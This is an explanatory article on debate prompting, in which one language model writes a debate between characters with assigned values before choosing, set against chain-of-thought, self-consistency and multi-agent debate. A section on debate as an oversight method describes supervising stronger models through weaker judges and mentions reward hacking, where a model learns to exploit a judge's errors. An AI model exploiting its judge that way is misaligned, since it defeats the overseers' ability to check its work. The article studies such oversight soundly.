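# Debate prompting: having a language model stage a debate between characters before it decides

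## What debate prompting is

Debate prompting is a way to get a decision from a large language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user describes a choice and asks the model to write a debate about it between characters who hold different values. A single model writes every speech and then makes the decision, with the debate as part of its input. The hope is that if one character makes a claim too quickly, another will object before the model commits to a decision.

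### How a language model writes a debate

A language model is a program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, which *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The software around the model draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page of dialogue. Everything the model has already written is therefore input for what it writes next, along with the user's instructions.

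Mainstream language models write strictly from left to right and never go back to change a token, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) explains. A diffusion model, the main alternative, starts from a sequence of random or blanked-out tokens and improves the whole sequence over several passes. Google's Gemma Diffusion and Inception's Mercury 2 are diffusion models. This makes only a limited difference to a debate, because diffusion models usually produce long texts block by block, from left to right. Gemma Diffusion works on 256 tokens at a time, roughly 200 English words. All but the shortest debates fill several blocks, so later speeches still depend on earlier ones that the model can no longer change.

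A language model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented the word "rabbit", and the line ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed the concept, the model ended the line in "habit" instead. So a model may already be planning toward a particular ending when the first character in a debate begins to speak. But the experiment tested only one line of verse, so it doesn't show how far ahead a model plans in an argument of several hundred words.

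Debate prompting also needs a model that can write two people with opposed interests in the same text. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of human writing, including novels, screenplays and interviews. To predict well what a person will say next, the model has to take into account what that person wants and believes. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate this with a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been pursuing it for months. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to track both people's aims and what Linda does not know. Marks and colleagues also argue that the helpful assistant a chatbot user meets is another such character, which developers refine in later training. They are unsure how complete that account is, but debate prompting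 does not depend on it.

Shanahan and colleagues explain that if a text opens with a brief description of a speaker, the most plausible continuation is the sort of thing such a speaker would say. The description leaves a lot open, and the model does not settle the rest in advance. In their example, a game of twenty questions, a chatbot that claims to have thought of an object has not picked one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. A debate character who "values honesty" is open in the same way. Each speech narrows down who the character is, and a second run of the same prompt can produce a different debate and a different decision.

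### The four parts

Debate prompting has four parts:

1. A choice. The prompt sets out a decision with at least two options, and gives the facts that bear on it.
2. Characters with stated values. The prompt tells the model what each speaker cares about. A name or a profession alone is not enough, since two accountants may want quite different things.
3. An exchange. The characters answer one another, so that a later speech can attack, accept or amend an earlier one.
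4. A decision rule. The prompt fixes how the debate turns into a decision: the characters vote, a judge decides, or the characters look for a compromise that they can accept.

The transcript is the text of the debate, and the verdict is the decision the model states after it. If the characters don't respond to each other, the model produces only a set of separate position statements. Debate prompting also needs a decision rule, because otherwise the model produces a piece of fiction and the user has to work out what follows from it.

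Given a prompt c, the model first draws a debate transcript t from P(t | c) and then a verdict v from P(v | c, t). The overall probability of a verdict is the sum, over all possible transcripts, of P(t | c) × P(v | c, t). What the characters say affects the verdict if P(v | c, t) changes with t. If it is the same for every transcript, the debate is rationalisation, meaning reasoning that supports an already settled answer without affecting it. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the debate has an effect, because the model still has the original prompt when it writes the verdict and could answer from that alone.

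### An invented example

Suppose that a model keeps the accounts of a small firm. It finds that a supplier has undercharged the firm by $4,000. It can report this now, or stay silent unless someone asks. The case is a value choice, a decision on which informed people differ because they weigh values differently, so that no answer key exists. One could use this prompt:

> You keep a small firm's accounts. A supplier has undercharged the firm by $4,000 and has not noticed. You can report this now or stay silent unless asked.
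>
> First write a debate, as a scene in prose, between two characters. Ines values honesty towards everyone, including the supplier. Walter values the owner's interests. Each speaks twice, answers the other's last point, and admits it when an objection succeeds. State no verdict until both have finished.
>
> Then choose a course that both could accept, given what they conceded. End with one line that begins "Verdict:" and says either "report now" or "stay silent unless asked".

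The transcript below is as invented as the case. No model wrote it, and a real one might have taken the argument elsewhere.

> Walter spoke first. "The supplier set the price and sent the bill. The owner has a tight month ahead, and $4,000 would cover somebody's wages. Nobody has asked us anything, so keeping quiet isn't lying."
>
> "The supplier thinks the account is settled, and we know it isn't," Ines said. "You're also counting that $4,000 as the owner's money, when the firm very likely still owes it. Once the supplier's bookkeeper finds the gap, the bill will come at a time we didn't choose, and the owner will already have spent the cash."
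>
> "Then I was wrong to call it a gain," Walter said. "It's a debt, and hiding it does the owner no favours. I still want us to tell the owner before we tell the supplier, and to ask for sixty days to pay."
>
> "I can accept both," Ines said, "if it happens today."
>
> We will tell the owner this morning and the supplier this afternoon, with a request for sixty days to pay.
>
> Verdict: report now.

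All four parts are present here. The decision rule is a compromise, which suits a cast of two because a vote between two speakers can end in a tie. A prompt could instead use a judge, either a third character or the model in its own voice.

The turning point is Walter's second speech, where he takes back his opening claim that the $4,000 is a gain for the owner. This is a revision, meaning that a later part of the output rejects or changes a claim from an earlier part. Walter's values stay the same, but Ines's argument from the owner's interests changes his belief about which course serves them. The two never directly debate whether the firm owes candour to a stranger at the owner's expense. They would have to if the supplier were closing down and nobody would ever check its books, because Ines's best argument would then fail. Prompting a model for concessions does not ensure that the characters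 make them on the point where their values conflict.

The instruction that a character must admit a successful objection is meant to encourage revision, but a model could follow it by writing a concession that the argument doesn't justify. A reader of a transcript should check whether the objection would trouble someone with the conceding speaker's values. Walter's concession passes this test because a hidden debt harms the owner.

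### Where the idea came from

Debate prompting has no single founding paper. An early mention appears in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), which looked for ways to get better answers from GPT-3 by rewording the request. OpenAI had introduced that language model in 2020. Reynolds and McDonell pointed out that a model that must answer in its first token has only a single pass of computation, whereas a person would first work things out in their head or on scratch paper. They proposed having the model write something before it answers, such as a step-by-step procedure, self-criticism or an elaboration of the question. They added "debate" in brackets after "self-criticism", but none of their worked prompts uses it. In one of those prompts, the model names the person best qualified to answer a question, and the user then puts the question to that person.

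A web guide that grew out of the paper, also in 2021, was more explicit and contained the main ingredients of debate prompting. It said that self-criticism could take the form of a debate between separate agents, which in a GPT-3 prompt meant speakers within one text. It also suggested using famous figures to represent sets of values, and warned against reaching a verdict too early.

Reynolds and McDonell described their work as building on experiments that GPT-3 users had shared on blogs and social media. Among others, they credited Zachary Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid, who in 2020 had used dialogues to take GPT-3 through mathematical problems one step at a time. In those dialogues, a human guided the model toward a correct calculation.

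Researchers have since built similar procedures under several names, usually calling the characters "personas". *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) introduced Solo Performance Prompting, in which one model writes all the parts. The model lists participants who could help with a task and writes a piece of advice from each. A leading character then drafts an answer, collects criticism and redrafts until every participant is satisfied, which is effectively a compromise rule. *Town Hall Debate Prompting* (Sandwar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also uses one model for the whole cast. The model picks its participants, runs three rounds in which each may rebut the others, and takes a vote. The prompt contains a central instruction of three sentences and one or two worked examples.

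Both procedures contain an exchange and a decision rule, as does the invented prompt above, but their characters differ from Ines and Walter. Wang and colleagues define a participant by expertise or by audience (a film enthusiast or a ten-year-old child, for example), and Sandwar and colleagues tend to use experts in fields such as logic or probability. These characters disagree about what is true but have no reason to disagree about what matters, so a result obtained with them on puzzles may not carry over to a choice like the undercharged invoice.

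Other work does focus on values. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) proposes an automated "moral parliament", in which an AI system simulates stakeholders with different values who deliberate, negotiate and vote, and then the system follows the outcome. Each moral theory would receive delegates according to how likely people think it is to be true, so the values are weighted before the debate starts. In the invoice example, by contrast, Ines and Walter have equal standing, and the prompt leaves the weighting to their argument.

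Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, applied a similar idea to medical dilemmas using what he called "LLM debate panels". Each panel had six members, such as a deontologist (who judges acts by duties and rules) or a disability rights advocate, who each represented an ethical framework or the viewpoint of an affected group. The panels resemble debate prompting in their use of characters, but they are not an instance of it, because Zohny describes the runs as multi-agent debates, in which separate model calls read and answer one another.

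## How it differs from direct questioning, chain-of-thought and other ways of making a model deliberate

The simplest alternative to a debate is direct questioning, which asks the model to decide without writing any reasoning first. For the undercharged invoice, the prompt would give the same facts and end with "Answer 'report now' or 'stay silent unless asked', and write nothing else." Any weighing of the options then has to happen inside the network as it produces those few words, where the user can't read it.

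Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step, in one voice, before it answers. An invented chain of thought about the invoice might run:

> The supplier set the price and sent the bill, and the firm has paid it in full. It isn't the firm's job to check a supplier's arithmetic. The owner has a tight month ahead, and $4,000 would cover somebody's wages. Silence isn't a lie when nobody has asked. The verdict is to stay silent unless asked.

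This chain starts from the same argument as Walter's first speech, and the model then acts on it. The model can object to its own argument in a single voice, and in another chain it might have noticed that the firm probably still owes the money. But an instruction to think step by step doesn't require any objections. In the debate, Ines speaks next, and the prompt requires her to answer Walter's point.

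Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, describe procedures of this kind as programs that draw one piece of text after another from a language model. With c for the prompt and v for the verdict, as before, the three procedures are:

- Direct questioning: draw v from P(v | c).
- Chain-of-thought: draw a line of reasoning r from P(r | c), then draw v from P(v | c, r).
- Debate prompting: draw a transcript t from P(t | c), then draw v from P(v | c, t).

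The prompt tells the model to answer at once in direct questioning, to reason in chain-of-thought, and to write a debate in debate prompting. In the last two methods, the model writes some text and then decides with that text in its input. Chain-of-thought allows any kind of reasoning, whereas debate prompting requires opposed positions that respond to each other. A chain of thought can meet that requirement by chance, but a debate prompt makes such texts much more likely and makes texts that argue for one option from start to finish much less likely.

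### What the opposed positions add

Each option gets an advocate if the person writing the prompt gives the characters values that favour different options. The characters also have to answer each other's objections. In a chain of thought, the model can mention a difficulty and move on, but in a debate, a character who ignores the last speaker's point is visibly breaking the instructions.

Neither feature adds information about the case. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) makes a similar point about messages between agents, using the Data Processing Inequality. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C everything in the model's input, and M the messages that the model writes from C. Then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Rewriting the input can lose information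 about the answer but can't create any. The same applies to a debate transcript, which a model also writes from its input. The invoice prompt doesn't mention whether the supplier audits its books, so if Ines says that it does, the model has made that up. The characters can bring in general knowledge from the model's training, but the model had that knowledge without a debate.

The theorem applies to an ideal reader who extracts everything the input implies, which real models do not do. Similarly, the digits of two large numbers determine their product, but most people need to write out the multiplication to find it. Tran and Kiela accept that if a model makes poor use of its input, a well-designed exchange may recover what a single pass would miss. A debate could, for example, draw out a consequence of the facts, such as the firm's probable debt. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer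 exists, so for a value choice it applies only to the factual questions that bear on the decision, such as whether the supplier could still claim the money.

The same model writes both Ines and Walter, so the debate doesn't involve a second mind. One character may catch the other's slip, because a model can get something right in one passage that it got wrong in another. But if the model consistently gets a rule of contract law wrong, both characters probably will too.

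### Self-critique, self-consistency and multi-agent debate

Self-critique has a model look for faults in its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests a version in which the model answers a question, reviews its answer, and then answers again with the review in its input. This takes three model calls, where a call is one request to the model and the text it returns. The reviewer has no values of its own and examines a single draft. If the draft recommends reporting the error, the review may check the reasoning without arguing for staying silent.

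*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) uses a form of self-critique that is closer to a debate. In a single call, the model must argue for a plausible alternative to its original answer, then choose an answer and state its confidence in each side. Fan, Yoon and Ji call this a "mini-debate" and use it to decide whether a question deserves a full debate between several agents. It isn't debate prompting, because the original side never replies to the critique and neither side represents a value.

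Self-consistency samples several chains of thought independently and takes the most common answer. This tends to filter out errors that vary from chain to chain. However, the model generates each chain without seeing the others, so it can't use one chain to rebut a bad argument in another. The chains may also all favour the same option. If a model leans strongly towards reporting the invoice, ten chains could all contain arguments for reporting it and none for staying silent.

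*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), an early example of multi-agent debate, had several copies of ChatGPT, usually three, first answer a question alone. Each copy then received the others' answers and updated its own, usually for two rounds. The prompts did not assign sides, though other designs do. In one set of prompts in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026), one call must defend an initial answer, another must disagree with it, and a moderator chooses between them.

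When agents answer alone first, each commits to a position before reading the others. A single transcript lacks this independence, because the model writes Ines's first speech with Walter's already in its input. Copies of one model are still only partly independent, since they tend to make the same mistakes. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) uses a standard formula for this, in which n copies whose votes have a correlation of ρ are worth n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent votes. If ρ is 0.25, nine copies are worth three independent votes, and no number of copies is worth more than four.

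### Debate as an oversight method

In AI safety research, "debate" often means a way of supervising AI systems in which a judge uses competing arguments to assess answers it may be unable to produce or check alone. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes this from debate that aims to produce a better answer.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. In their example, Alice and Bob advise the judge on where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes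 only two weeks. Because the game is zero-sum, Alice has a reason to look for flaws in Bob's answer, so the judge doesn't need to think of the passport. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say experiments must test this claim for each setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" draws an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one agent supplies an answer x to a question q and H checks it, the pair can settle whether some x exists that H accepts. Problems of this form make up the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, the question becomes whether some x exists that H accepts whatever y is, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each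 further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the debaters always find the best available move, a debate with polynomially many turns can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which contains all of NP. Debate prompting doesn't guarantee such play, because the model isn't trained to make its characters win.

The two methods also treat concessions differently. In Irving and colleagues' game, an agent that changes its answer partway through admits defeat. If Alice drops Alaska and suggests Hawaii, Bob should win. Debate prompting encourages such changes, and Walter's concession made an agreement possible. The methods also differ in when the debate takes place. Irving and colleagues use debates to train the agents, which can then answer questions without debating.

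*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested oversight debate without training the debaters. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for opposing answers to a question about it, over three rounds of at most 150 words per speech. The judge could not read the story. When the debaters were GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, other models acting as judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without a debate. For human judges the figures were 88% and 60%. The debaters could quote passages from the story, so the debates gave the judge new information, whereas a model that writes its own debate can already read anything its characters could quote.

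Oversight debates without a hidden text have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading the debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but weaker models gained little in most settings and sometimes did worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped a model judge when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In debate prompting, the same model is both judge and debaters, so the critic has no such advantage, and success in oversight debate is therefore weak evidence that debate prompting works.

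The debaters in an oversight debate can also share one model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single Google model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. Each role had its own prompt and private reasoning, and a weaker model chose the winner. The critic made it harder for the solver to learn to exploit the judge's errors. This was still oversight debate, because the purpose was to help a weaker judge supervise a stronger model.

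The table below compares the methods. "Context" means the text that a call has as its input.

| Method | Model calls | Context | Positions | Who decides | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | One | Prompt only | Free | The model, at once | A quick answer |
| Chain-of-thought | One | Shared | Free, in one voice | The model, after reasoning | Working through steps |
| Self-critique | Usually three | Later calls read earlier output | Free | The model, in its new answer | Repairing a draft |
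| Self-consistency | One per sample | Separate | Free | A count of the answers | Outvoting chance errors |
| Multi-agent debate | One per agent per round | Separate, with messages passed between agents | Free or assigned | A vote or a moderator | A better answer |
| Oversight debate | One per speech, plus any model judge | Separate; the judge reads the speeches | Opposed, usually assigned | A human or a weaker model | Supervising a stronger model |
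| Debate prompting | One | Shared | Values assigned, conclusions free to change | A vote, a judge or a compromise | Meeting objections before deciding |

### Three borderline cases

A list of pros and cons covers both sides of a choice but doesn't show how one item affects another. For the invoice, the reasons to stay silent might include "saves the firm $4,000", and the reasons to report might include "the firm probably still owes the $4,000". The debt cancels most of the saving, as Walter recognises when he withdraws his claim, but in the list the two look like separate considerations to weigh against each other. A model could add a reply to each item and strike out any item its reply refutes. That would be a structured chain of thought, and it would still need characters with different values to count as debate prompting.

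A panel of experts who all want the same thing can debate facts, but it lacks the difference in values that defines debate prompting. Suppose an accountant, a lawyer and a bookkeeper discuss the invoice, and the prompt tells all of them to protect the owner. They may argue about whether the supplier can reclaim the money and correct one another's mistakes. But if they agree that it can't, they have no reason left to report the error, and nobody on the panel argues for honesty towards the supplier.

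The hardest case to classify is a debate in which each speech comes from a separate call to the same model. It counts as multi-agent debate, but *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that it can be equivalent to a debate within one conversation. The model draws each message from a distribution that depends on its current instructions and the history it can read. If separate calls and a single conversation supply the same instructions and history at every step, they produce the same distribution over transcripts. The proof also assumes that any outside tools behave predictably, that the choice of the next speaker depends only on the visible history, and that the software selects tokens the same way in both setups.

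The text included in each call therefore matters more than the number of calls. If Walter's call includes the full prompt, Ines's description and every earlier speech, a result from the separate calls should carry over to a single transcript. The two setups are not equivalent if his call leaves out Ines's instructions or if he has private notes that she can't read. They also differ if two different models play the parts, because one model can't be relied on to reproduce another's choices.

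### Comparing methods at equal cost

A debate between two characters, with three rounds and 100 words a speech, is 600 words long. A short chain of thought takes perhaps 150 to 200 words, so three or four would fit in the same length. If one debate does better than one chain, the characters' argument may have helped, or any extra 400 words of reasoning might have helped just as much. A fair test therefore compares a debate with several chains of thought with the same total length. For a choice between two options, three chains of 200 words work well because a majority vote among them can't tie.

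Whether debate appears to outperform majority voting can depend on how many responses the vote uses. In an early experiment by Huang and colleagues, three copies of GPT-3.5, a now outdated model, debated grade-school mathematics problems. Each copy answered once and revised its answer twice, making nine responses in all. The debate solved 83.0% of the problems, slightly more than the 82.5% solved by a majority vote over three independent samples, but less than the 88.2% solved by a vote over nine.

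Later tests of multi-agent debate mostly agree. Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency in 980 matched settings, and self-consistency did at least as well in 93% of them. They attribute this to the agents' fixed token limit, which covered both reading and reasoning, so every message they read left fewer tokens for reasoning. The difference nearly disappeared when the limit was loose. *MADIAVE* (2025) reports an exception on a task that involved inferring unstated product attributes. A five-round debate between two agents scored 87.91%, compared with 86.69% for a majority vote over ten separate calls. All of these experiments used separate calls, so they don't measure debate prompting itself, but they do show what a fair comparison looks like.

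Studies that compare debate with other methods at equal compute can match the number of responses, model calls or tokens. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) matched a debate to nine independent samples by number of responses. The debate generated 1.06 times as many tokens as the samples but used 3.4 times as many in total, because the agents had to reread one another's answers in each round. *MADIAVE* matched the number of calls, which also doesn't account for a debate's longer inputs.

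Debate prompting avoids most of this rereading by producing the whole debate in one call. If each of the six speeches came from a separate call, the model would have to read a total of 1,500 words of earlier speeches, plus another 600 in a final call for the verdict. Within one call, the software can keep its intermediate results for the earlier text and process only what is new, so the number of words written is a reasonable first measure of the computation used. A reasoning model may also write a long chain of thought before the debate begins, and a fair comparison has to count those words too.

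Another possible control is a single chain of thought as long as the debate, but a model may not write more just because it is allowed to. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gave models ten times the usual output limit and told them to try several approaches and check their work. On one set of mathematics problems, a Qwen model's output rose from 207 tokens to only 630. A fair test should compare methods using the number of tokens they actually produce.

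The same rule applies to value choices, although a majority vote can't identify a correct answer there. Three chains of thought show how consistently the model favours one option. If all three recommend reporting the invoice and a debate does too, the debate hasn't changed the decision, however good its arguments are. If the three disagree, a different verdict from one debate may be due to chance, and a tester would need to run both methods many times to find out.

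## Characters that stand for values

Debate prompting needs characters who want different things, but the prompt usually describes each in only a sentence or two. For example, Ines "values honesty towards everyone, including the supplier", and Walter "values the owner's interests". From these descriptions, the model has to work out what each would say about an unpaid $4,000.

A character's description represents a value if it makes the model more likely to write the arguments that a person with that value would give. With Walter's description, the model should be more likely to write "the owner has a tight month ahead" than with Ines's, and less likely to write "the supplier thinks the account is settled." A user can test this by swapping the two descriptions and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model doesn't have to hold either value to write these arguments.

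Shanahan and colleagues explain that a model fills in the rest of a character by drawing on archetypes from the huge range of characters in its training text. The loyal bookkeeper is a familiar figure, so the model can supply Walter's worry about wages without instructions. However, a long dialogue can override the opening description. In a debate that encourages concessions, a character may end up arguing from the other side's values. If Walter announced that strangers deserve candour whatever the harm to the owner, the model would no longer be playing the character it was given, and the user would learn nothing from the concession about what a loyal bookkeeper could accept.

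The 2021 web guide that described an early form of debate prompting recommended using archetypes. It suggested that, instead of spelling out the criteria for a moral answer, a user could put the question to Mahatma Gandhi or to Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended self-interest. Each name brings biases and assumptions that would take paragraphs to write out, but the user doesn't choose which ones. Rand seems likely to side with Walter, but she also counted honesty among the virtues, so a model could have her argue for reporting the error.

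### Four ways to define a character

A prompt can define a character by a moral theory, a stake in the outcome, a named value or a demographic profile. Some of these definitions leave more for the model to infer than others.

A character may need more instruction than the name of a moral theory, even though such theories have a large literature. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), which describes a system for ethics discussions among students, reports that telling a model to "adopt a deontological perspective" often produced vague or convoluted replies in pilot sessions. The team turned each theory into a fictional student and agreed on three ideas that each character had to contribute at every stage. ADEPT, the system behind Zohny's debate panels, uses longer specifications, which include a principle, typical questions, criteria for deciding and "forbidden moves". For example, the deontologist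 may not treat consequences as decisive.

Characters that stand for values are easy to tell apart, but Zohny warns of "philosophical neatness", since real people reason less consistently. His deontologist rejected one policy outright because it gave some patients an extra ticket in a tie-breaking lottery. This character is a textbook stereotype, more rigid than most deontologists.

A stakeholder is someone whom the decision affects or who has to carry it out, such as an intensive-care nurse. Stakeholders raise practical problems that a theory leaves out, and a personal stake can strongly affect what a model writes. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had models rate blame in everyday disputes from 1 (the narrator is at fault) to 5 (the others are). GPT-4o gave an average rating of 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 when told to imagine being the narrator, and 1.82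 when told to imagine being the narrator's opponent. Assigning the two sides of a dispute to two characters is therefore a reliable way to get a disagreement. But a job title reveals little about a character's values, and the model may fall back on a stereotype, such as a compassionate nurse or a cautious lawyer. ADEPT avoids some of this by giving its nurse an explicit principle, which is to put patient welfare and the relief of suffering first.

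Named values often come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, which includes power, security, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) wrote ten short descriptions of people, each devoted to a different value, and gave them to seven models. The person who values power, for instance, cares about status, prestige and control over people and resources.

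The models then answered yes-or-no questions about politics, religion, ethics and personality. The descriptions changed the answers greatly, mostly as the theory predicts. Characters devoted to tradition and order agreed with conservative political statements more often than characters devoted to novelty and independence. In a separate test, Yehudai and colleagues compared how the ten values relate to one another in models and in people, and the models scored between 71 and 88 out of 100 for similarity. Some of this agreement may come from descriptions of Schwartz's theory, which dates from 1992, in the models' training data. Still, two sentences about a value can shift a model's answers in a coherent direction, at least on questionnaires.

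A character with one overriding value is a caricature, though. Yehudai and colleagues cite research in which up to 53% of people had no single dominant value. A model with no value description represented those people best. Schwartz's circle also fits some disputes badly. Walter's loyalty to the owner is closest to benevolence, and Ines's concern for a stranger is closest to universalism. These values are adjacent on the circle, yet they support opposite decisions about the invoice.

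A demographic profile doesn't specify a character's values, so the model has to infer them from the group. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five models write self-descriptions for members of 15 groups, defined by gender and by race or ethnicity. The texts for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern characters were less varied and relied more on words that marked the group as different. All the prompts were in English, but up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic characters were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for other ethnic groups. Indicating the group through a surname, or through an interview in which the character states it, reduced the stereotyping.

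Adding an explicit view to the profile doesn't always solve the problem. According to a literature summary in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), models sometimes replace a character's assigned position with attitudes they associate with the character's demographic group. For most decisions, a stakeholder with a stated value, like Walter, is better. The stake supplies practical arguments, and the value specifies what the character wants.

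### What changes with the cast

Zohny tested the effect of the cast on a hospital dilemma. Within 72 hours, 58 patients will need a ventilator, and the hospitals have 32. Each panel had to choose one of four rules:

1. Give the ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassess every 48 hours, and move a ventilator to someone else if its user's outlook becomes too poor.
2. Rank patients by the same forecast. If patients tie for the last ventilator, hold a lottery with extra tickets for front-line health staff and people from the most deprived areas.
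3. Allocate the ventilators once, by forecast, and never take one away to give it to another patient.
4. Follow rule 1, but add points for essential workers.

OpenAI's o3, now an old model, wrote each character's speeches in separate calls. The characters made opening statements, rebutted one another and voted in secret. The second panel kept four members of the first and replaced the other two. The characters voted as follows:

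| Character | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Rule 2 | Rule 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| Consequentialist | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| Virtue ethicist | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | Rule 2 | Absent |
| Care ethicist | Rule 2 | Absent |
| Deontologist | Absent | Rule 3 |
| Legal adviser | Absent | Rule 2 |

Both panels chose rule 2 by four votes to two, but only the disability-rights advocate voted for it both times. In the first panel, the objections to moving ventilators concerned intentional killing and the dread it would cause families. In the second, the legal adviser claimed that no English authority supports withdrawing a ventilator solely to give it to someone else. The consequentialist told the first panel that rule 1 would save six to nine more people than a fixed allocation, but in the second panel it counted lawsuits,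 lost public trust and staff departures against rule 1 and concluded that rule 2 was better. Zohny points out that the character never explained where the new figures came from.

Zohny credits the new members with changing the votes of the others, but he ran each panel only once. Three of the four continuing characters changed their votes, and some of them might have done so if he had run the first panel again. The unchanged outcome is also hard to interpret. Rule 2 may be a policy that people with many different values can accept, or, as Zohny acknowledges, o3 may lean towards it whichever characters are speaking. In one wargame, "strict pacifists" and "aggressive sociopaths" made similar choices, so a verdict that stays the same when the characters change isn't necessarily a sign of good deliberation.

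Liu and colleagues ran a much larger study using 131 relationship disputes from a Reddit forum, choosing only cases on which human judges had split evenly. They drew 500 characters who varied in age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The four models they used, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, are now out of date.

Ideology and personality had the strongest effects on a character's first rating, and social class had no significant effect. Characters on the libertarian left blamed the narrator the least, and those on the authoritarian right the most. But in three of the four models, every group blamed the narrator on average, and the traits changed only the degree of blame. Qwen3's characters more often blamed the other people in the story, so on average the choice of model affected who got the blame more than the choice of character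 did.

Characters still disagreed about many individual disputes. For each dispute, Liu and colleagues sampled ten pairs of characters with conflicting ratings and had two separate agents debate for up to five rounds. Libertarian characters reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones. Characters low in openness or agreeableness reached agreement less often, but when they did, they were more likely to end up with their original rating. If the decision rule is a compromise and the prompt makes Walter stubborn and Ines agreeable, the verdict may therefore favour Walter for reasons unrelated to their values. It is safer to give the characters different values but similar temperaments.

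The wording of the prompts probably explains part of these results. The description of low openness includes a lack of intellect and a tendency to be conservative, and the description of low agreeableness includes immorality and selfishness. The prompts already contained these stereotypes and mixed personality with ideology, so the study can't fully separate the two.

Zohny used a separate call for each speaker, as did Liu and colleagues. Characters may be less distinct when one call writes the whole cast. Triem (2024), in *Tipping the Balance*, compared the two approaches by running a hundred debates of each kind about US court decisions. When one model instance voiced all three speakers, the conversation followed a pre-set cadence, and Triem judged it ineffective at simulating individuals. Current models write much better dialogue, but users can check for this problem by covering the names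 in a transcript and seeing whether the speakers are still recognisable.

### Which values appear in AI-written debates

A debate can mention many values without making clear how they conflict. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, compared debates on 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions with debates on the same topics written by five AI systems, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The speakers argued for or against a motion and had no assigned values, so the study shows what models do when the prompt doesn't specify what a speaker cares about.

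Another model scored each argument on Schwartz's ten values, and Li and colleagues converted the scores into shares that add up to one. Their main measures were:

- Coverage, the number of values that make up at least 5% of the debate.
- Overlap, the fraction of the three most prominent values that an AI debate shares with the human debate on the same topic.
- Entropy, H = −Σ P(v) log P(v), where P(v) is the share of value v. It is zero if a text appeals to only one value and rises as the appeals spread more evenly over several.
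- Stability, which is higher when the shares change less from one speech to the next on the same side.
- Drift, the difference between a side's first and last speeches.

The AI debates covered slightly more values on average (5.4 to 5.6) than the human debates (4.9), and shared about two of their top three values with them. The clearest difference was within individual speeches, where the entropy of the values averaged 1.25 for people and between 1.47 and 1.55 for the AI systems. If the logarithms are natural, these figures correspond to an even spread over 3.5 values for people and 4.3 to 4.7 for AI. The gap was much smaller across whole debates, so people focused on fewer values in each speech and covered others in other speeches.

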